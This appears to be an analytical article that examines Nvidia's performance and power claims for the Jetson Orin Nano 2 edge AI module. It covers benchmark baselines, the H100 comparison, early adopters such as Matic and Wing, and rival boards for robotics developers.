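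- Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) reports 18 tokens per second in llama.cpp.
- Antwon (2026), in *Benchmarking Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on the Jetson Orin Nano Super*, measured 15.9 with Nvidia's 4-bit file, and between 15.6 and 20.2 across 15 compressed versions.
- Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron3 Nano 4B* gives 12.7, with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and an answer of 128. This may be lower because it includes some of the time spent reading the prompt.

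A doubling would therefore mean at least 36, 32 or 25 tokens per second, depending on which baseline Nvidia used. "More than 20" could include any of these, but someone announcing a doubling would normally quote the larger number. A speed of 20 tokens per second would be 11% faster than Nvidia's figure for the old module and slightly slower than the best result in Antwon's test.

Bandwidth isn't what limits this model's speed. Nvidia's 4-bit file uses 5.7 bits per weight on average, so it takes up 2.8 GB. At that size, 120 GB/s would allow about 42 tokens per second. On the Super, the model used only 44% of the available bandwidth. A better graphics processor could speed up a model like this, which makes the modest figure more surprising.

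Talla may have meant the older Nemotron Nano 9B v2. Nvidia says the 4-billion-parameter model is up to twice as fast as the 9B, which would put the 9B at about 9 tokens per second on the old module. Talla's figure of more than 20 would then be more than double the old speed. But at 5.7 bits per weight, the 9B model would take up about 6.4 GB, nearly all the usable memory, and bandwidth would limit it to 19 tokens per second, so it could reach Talla's figure only with a more compressed file or speculative decoding. He could also have been quoting the 4B model's speed in the 15-watt mode, where Nvidia claims only to match the Super and 20 tokens per second would be about right.

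### The comparison with an H100

Talla also compared the new module with the H100, an Nvidia data-center processor, which he said generates 30 to 40 tokens per second on a larger model. The comparison makes the small module sound more than half as fast as a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The comparison is misleading because 30 to 40 tokens per second is roughly what one user receives, and an H100 serves many users at once. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, data centers group requests so the processor can use each weight it fetches for many tokens instead of one. If 50 people each received 35 tokens per second, the processor would generate 1,750 tokens per second.

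Jetson AI Lab's results for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B show the same effect on a smaller scale. On the AGX Thor, the program vLLM went from 43 to 193 tokens per second, apparently because it was handling several requests at once, which a robot answering one person can't do.

The models are also different sizes. The cloud company Ori measured 223 tokens per second on an H-series data-center processor with the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. That model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, at 8 bits each, so the processor reads about 3 GB per token, close to the size of the 4B model's file on a Jetson. With a similar amount to read, the data-center processor was about 11 times as fast as the Orin Nano 2, based on Talla's figure.

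His comparison does support the narrower claim that a person talking to a robot with an Orin Nano 2 might see words appear more than half as fast as from a large model in a data center. Even 20 tokens per second is several times faster than people speak. The comparison doesn't show that the module has half the H100's performance or that its answers would be as good.

### A test that would settle the claims

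An independent tester would need to run both modules with the same cooling, JetPack version, inference program and model files. The Super should run at 15 and 25 watts, and the Orin Nano 2 at 15 and 40 watts, plus 25 if Nvidia offers that mode. The tester should measure power at the module's input rather than rely on the mode's rated wattage. Each run should last until the module reaches a steady temperature, since a cool module can run faster than it could in a sealed product.

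The comparison needs at least three workloads: text generation with an 8-billion-parameter model, text generation with a model of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and short answers from a vision language model about images it hasn't processed before. Testers should report prefill and decode results separately for both modules, first without speculative decoding and then with it. A few repeats would be enough, because *LazyWeights* found that results on the Super varied by at most 0.6% between runs.

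MLPerf, an industry benchmark with set rules, could supply some of this. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (Daws, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jetson Thor was tested in the September round, which included AI agents working through multi-step tasks. Results for both the Orin Nano 2 and the Super under similar rules would be much more useful than the launch figures.

The power claim would hold if the new module at 15 watts matched the Super at 25 watts on all three workloads and used 40% less measured energy. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest test of the doubling claim. Without speculative decoding, it should reach about 27 tokens per second and can't exceed 30. If performance doubled on the other workloads but not on this one, Nvidia's claim would be true only as "up to" double the performance.

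## August to December 2026: first adopters and the wait for hardware

Matic, which makes a robot vacuum cleaner, is the only company that has publicly committed to using the Orin Nano 2 in a product. Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, plans to evaluate it. Cognex, which makes inspection cameras for factories, and Doosan Bobcat, which makes small construction machines, appear to have published no plans for it.

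Nvidia seems to have announced nothing more about the module's price or release date since August. Anyone who needs a computer immediately has to choose between an older Jetson and a rival board.

### What "adopt and explore" covers

Nvidia wrote that Cognex, Doosan Bobcat and Matic are "among the first to adopt and explore" the new computer. That could mean anything from a trial to a firm order, and Nvidia gives details only for Matic. Dotson overstated this when he reported that all three companies and Wing were "already working to build" it into robots. Demaitre's wording, "evaluating or using", fits the evidence better.

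| Company | Product | Jetson in use now | Plan for the Orin Nano 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matic | Robot vacuum cleaner | Orin Nano, 4 GB | Will ship it "as soon as it is available" |
| Wing | Delivery drones | Orin Nano Super | Will evaluate it |
| Cognex | Factory inspection systems | Probably the 16 GB Orin NX | No details |
| Doosan Bobcat | Compact loaders and similar machines | Unknown | No details |

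Cognex already sells a Jetson-based controller, the In-Sight 6900, which it launched in April (Cognex, 2026). It inspects parts on a production line without a separate PC. *High-Powered Vision Controller At The Edge Of Production* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that it can synchronize several cameras and handle images of up to 65 megapixels. One of its tools learns to sort parts from as few as 10 to 20 example images, and another marks defects pixel by pixel.

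New Equipment Digest's *In-Sight 6900 Vision Controller Runs Edge AI Without External PCs* gives the controller's peak performance as 157 TOPS, the same figure Nvidia gives for the 16 GB Orin NX. The Orin Nano 2 lacks the deep learning accelerators that supply about half of the Orin NX's total. Cognex may therefore want the new module for a cheaper controller rather than as a replacement in the 6900.

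Doosan Bobcat's most likely use for the Orin Nano 2 is Jobsite Companion, a voice assistant for its loader operators, though this link is a guess. The operator presses a button and speaks, and the machine carries out the command. ForConstructionPros' *Doosan Bobcat Introduces New AI and Electric Equipment Concepts* describes it as a prototype that works without a cloud connection, which is useful on a remote building site. Equipment World's *Doosan Bobcat Partners With “Robot Brain Builder” for Autonomous Equipment* reports that it will be an option on new loaders. A small language model in 8 GB of memory could do this job, and a loader can easily supply 40 watts.

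Doosan Bobcat's plans for autonomous machines are at an earlier stage. In an article on its work with the Doosan group, NVIDIA says only that Doosan Bobcat "plans to explore" its technology in construction, landscaping and farm equipment. iVT International reports that Doosan Bobcat also signed a memorandum in June with the Korean company Maum.AI. They will test models that turn camera images and an instruction into machine movements.

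### Matic: what runs on the robot

Matic's vacuum cleaner navigates with five cameras and no laser scanner. It maps the home, distinguishes rugs from hard floors, and steers around shoes and cables. All of this runs on board and needs mapping software and conventional vision networks rather than a language model.

In August, Matic added Cues, a feature that lets users control its robot with spoken commands and gestures. The robot detects the phrase "Hey Matic" and the user's gestures by itself, then uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to interpret the spoken command (Vasanth, 2026, *The Robot That Understands Your Family*). Matic chose Gemini because it handles more than 70 languages and a wide range of commands.

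Two weeks later, on the day of Nvidia's announcement, Matic's chief executive wrote in *Twice the Intelligence. Still Nothing Leaves Your Home* (Dalal, 2026) that Cues is "processed entirely on the robot". That is wrong for spoken commands. Gizmodo's *Matic’s Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now* also reports that Gemini processes them in the cloud, and that Cues is the first Matic feature its reviewer knows of that needs an internet connection.

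Memory is the main obstacle to moving this work onto the robot. According to Gizmodo, the current robot has only 4 GB, and Nvidia's voice assistant for the Reachy Mini robot needs 4.5 GB.

The voice assistant described in Jetson AI Lab's *Reachy Mini Jetson Assistant* would leave Matic room for mapping and navigation on the existing 8 GB Orin Nano, so Matic doesn't need the new chip to run one on board. The Orin Nano 2 would mainly make the assistant faster.

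That speed would matter most when someone points at a mess and says "clean this". Gizmodo's reviewer found that the robot cleans the spot the user points at without recognizing the mess. A vision language model could identify the mess and choose between vacuuming and mopping. We estimated earlier that the new module could cut the time for a short answer from 3.8 seconds to 2.3. People would notice that difference, but either delay might be tolerable for a cleaning robot.

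Matic should benefit more from the Orin Nano 2 than a customer upgrading from the Super would. Barrientos identifies the processor in Matic's robot vacuum as a Jetson Orin Nano in *The Matic Robot Vacuum Drives Itself Off a Ramp to Greet You*. Moving from the 4 GB version to the Orin Nano 2 would raise memory bandwidth from at most 51 GB/s to 120 GB/s, and peak speed from at most 34 TOPS to 78 TOPS.

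The benefit for battery life is less certain. Dalal expects a longer runtime on the same battery, but Nvidia's 40% saving is relative to the 8 GB Super in its 25-watt mode. If Matic's smaller module already draws less than 15 watts, the new one could shorten the runtime. The vacuum and wheel motors also use power, so a change in the computer's power draw has less effect on runtime.

### When Matic might ship it

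Dalal says Matic will ship the Orin Nano 2 as soon as it is available, possibly as early as the first half of 2027. But Matic's other co-founder, Mehul Nariyawala, told Gizmodo that the company wants to "maximize this hardware" before working on a new robot, and Gizmodo concludes that a successor in 2027 is unlikely. Both statements could be true if Matic puts the new module into its current robot, which should be easier because the module's physical format is unchanged.

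Existing robots would still have 4 GB of memory, and The Star's *US robot vacuum maker one-ups China rivals with voice commands* (2026) reports that Matic had sold over 13,000 by August. Matic therefore still has a reason to develop the smaller on-board model it has promised, which Nariyawala expects to provide "80% of the benefit" within that limit.

Cost could also affect the plan. Nariyawala told Gizmodo that the price of 4 GB of memory had risen from $12 last year to about $120. That rise of about $27 per gigabyte is close to the $25 per gigabyte that Nvidia added to the prices of several modules in July, further evidence that memory caused Nvidia's increases. Matic planned to raise the price of its robot from $1,245 to $1,495 in September, citing memory and other components.

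At Nariyawala's price, the 8 GB in an Orin Nano 2 would cost $240. Nvidia presumably pays less for memory than a small vacuum maker does, but unless memory gets cheaper, the new module is unlikely to cost much less than the $399 Nvidia charges for the current one. Dalal's promise of a price "families can actually afford" depends on the module's price, which Nvidia hasn't published.

### Wing: a drone at 29 meters per second

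Wing already uses the Orin Nano Super in its delivery fleet. AVweb's *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones* reports that the companies gave no timeline for evaluating the new module or putting it into service. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* reports well over a million deliveries, so a failed upgrade would put an established service at risk.

According to StorageReview, the new module is intended to handle sensor processing, obstacle avoidance and routing on Wing's aircraft. Wing's drone cruises at 104 km/h, or 29 meters per second, according to the company's slides. A vision language model might need 2.3 seconds to examine an image and answer, and the drone would travel 67 meters in that time. Obstacle avoidance therefore needs a small vision network that can process many frames per second.

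A language model could help while the drone hovers over a delivery address. For example, it could check whether the yard is clear, or recognize that what looks like a flat place to put a parcel is a trampoline. Wing hasn't said it plans to do this.

Lower power would help, but not by much. Wing's slides give the drone's weight as 5.3 kg and its payload as 1.05 kg, so a full load brings it to about 6.4 kg. The power needed for level flight is the aircraft's weight multiplied by its speed and divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. With a ratio of 10, which is generous for a small drone with extra propellers for hovering, that is about 180 watts:

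62 newtons × 29 m/s ÷ 10 ≈ 180 watts

Cutting the computer's power from 25 watts to 15 would save 10 watts, less than 6% of the flight power. The real share would be smaller because motors and propellers waste energy and hovering takes much more power than cruising. Wing may care more about getting extra performance from the same power or having less heat to remove.

### What the hardware partners do

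Nvidia also names 22 companies that are building carrier boards, complete computers or software around Jetson modules. They range from small engineering firms to Aptiv, a large supplier of car electronics. A robot maker can hire one of them instead of employing its own circuit-board designers and Linux specialists.

Antmicro sells a carrier board for the Orin Nano and Orin NX and publishes the board's design. A customer can build a prototype on the standard board, then ask Antmicro to change its shape and connectors for the final product. Aethero used customized versions for computers that operate in space.

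The customer then needs a version of Linux with drivers for that board. Antmicro builds one, tests the hardware with it, and supplies a system for updating devices already in use. It also has tools for compressing AI models and measuring their speed on the finished device. For the Orin Nano 2, much of the work will probably be in the drivers and testing, since the module is the same size as its predecessor.

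Modules also simplify purchasing during a memory shortage. Su points out that a Jetson comes with its memory, so the manufacturer doesn't have to find and test memory chips itself. The manufacturer still pays for the shortage through Nvidia's prices.

### Three million developers and 10,000 companies

Nvidia's figure of more than 3 million developers covers its whole robotics software range, including tools for simulating robots on a PC, so it doesn't show how many people use a Jetson. The total may also include many who stopped years ago, because the announcement describes the developers in one place as people who "have built" on the software and in another as people who "are building" on it.

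ROS, which also runs on non-Nvidia computers, has nearly 1.3 million users, according to *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development* (Washabaugh, 2026). If Nvidia counts more than twice as many robotics developers, it is probably using a looser definition.

The figure of 10,000 companies covers every Jetson model and includes companies still developing a product. According to Demaitre, Talla told reporters that "thousands" of companies ship products with entry-level Jetsons. That number is more relevant to the Orin Nano 2, but neither figure measures sales. Even a prominent customer can be a small buyer. Matic, one of the four customers Nvidia named, had sold about 13,000 robots in two years.

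### Nvidia's robotics news since August

Nvidia's robotics announcements this autumn were mostly about software and larger computers. In September, the company released Isaac ROS 5.0, which adds Nvidia-accelerated components to ROS and instructions that help AI agents set up a robot. According to Washabaugh, the release's library for tracking an object's position and orientation is up to 5.5 times faster. Several of the partner projects she describes use Jetson Thor.

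Nvidia's main robotics announcement at its Berlin conference in October was an expansion of Isaac, its set of tools for developing robots. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Agile Robots will sell a humanoid based on Jetson Thor from early 2027, but doesn't mention the Orin Nano 2. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) focuses on data centers and security for AI agents.

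A robot demonstration in Berlin also showed problems that faster chips alone would not solve. *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* (Liang, 2026) reports weaknesses in the robot's movement, reliability and understanding of instructions. Nvidia continued to work on such problems in November by introducing new simulation tools and GR00T 2, a new version of its AI model for controlling robots. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots delicate tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

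### What a buyer can use now

The Orin Nano Super is the best choice for a developer who plans to move to the Orin Nano 2, because a model that fits on one should fit on the other. If Nvidia's power claim is right, running the Super in its 25-watt mode also shows how fast the new module will be at 15 watts.

A product that needs more memory or a hardware video encoder can use the 16 GB Orin NX, but the module alone costs $999. Manufacturers already build the Orin NX into equipment such as the factory cameras described in Vision Systems Design's *Gocator 2D Cameras* (2026).

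Nvidia's July price rises led some robotics developers to consider other companies' computers. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, the original poster worried that students and hobbyists could no longer afford a Jetson. Another wrote that a price rise is manageable for one robot, but "two hundred is a different conversation". At list prices, 200 of the 8 GB Orin Nano modules now cost $20,000 more, and 200 of the 16 GB Orin NX modules cost $80,000 more.

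The table compares the Jetsons with three alternatives that came up in the discussion. A dash means there is no confirmed figure or the figure varies by board.

| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super kit | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | $399 |
| Orin NX module | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | $999 |
| VENTUNO Q (Qualcomm chip) | 16 GB | – | – | $260 with a discount code |
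| Boards with Rockchip's RK3588 | 8 GB | Under 50 GB/s | – | From $200 |
| PCs with AMD's Strix Halo | Up to 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 45–120 W | – |

The VENTUNO Q has twice the Super's memory for about two thirds of the price, so it could hold a 12-billion-parameter model that the Super can't. Its memory bandwidth is worth checking before buying, because it could make such a model too slow to be useful. The forum post describes the board as just released, and nobody in the discussion reported using it on a robot.

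RK3588 boards are cheap and compact, but their low bandwidth makes them a poor choice for language models. One forum user wrote that Linux drivers for video encoding were still missing, while another recommended the chip for its hardware encoder. Someone who had worked with Rockchip boards warned that their immature software causes problems later.

By the bandwidth rule, Strix Halo could run a language model about 2.5 times as fast as the Super, and it has room for much larger ones. But it needs far more power, which rules it out for a small drone. One developer was moving lighter vision work to small PCs with Intel graphics, though another noted that such PCs generally draw more power than Arm-based computers like the Jetson.

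The Israeli company Hailo instead makes accelerators that draw only a few watts and plug into another computer, such as a Raspberry Pi. The Hailo-8 is for conventional vision networks, while the newer Hailo-10H has its own memory and can run small language models. Developers have to convert each model with Hailo's software, so they should check that the software supports their model before they buy.

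Software is the main reason to stay with Nvidia. Many robotics programs use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its graphics processors, and none of these rivals can run them without changes. One forum user concluded that developers who can't rewrite such programs have "really no alternative". For a single robot, a few weeks of rewriting would cost far more than the $150 Nvidia added to the kit's price. A company building thousands of robots could recover the cost of switching, particularly if its software doesn't depend on CUDA.
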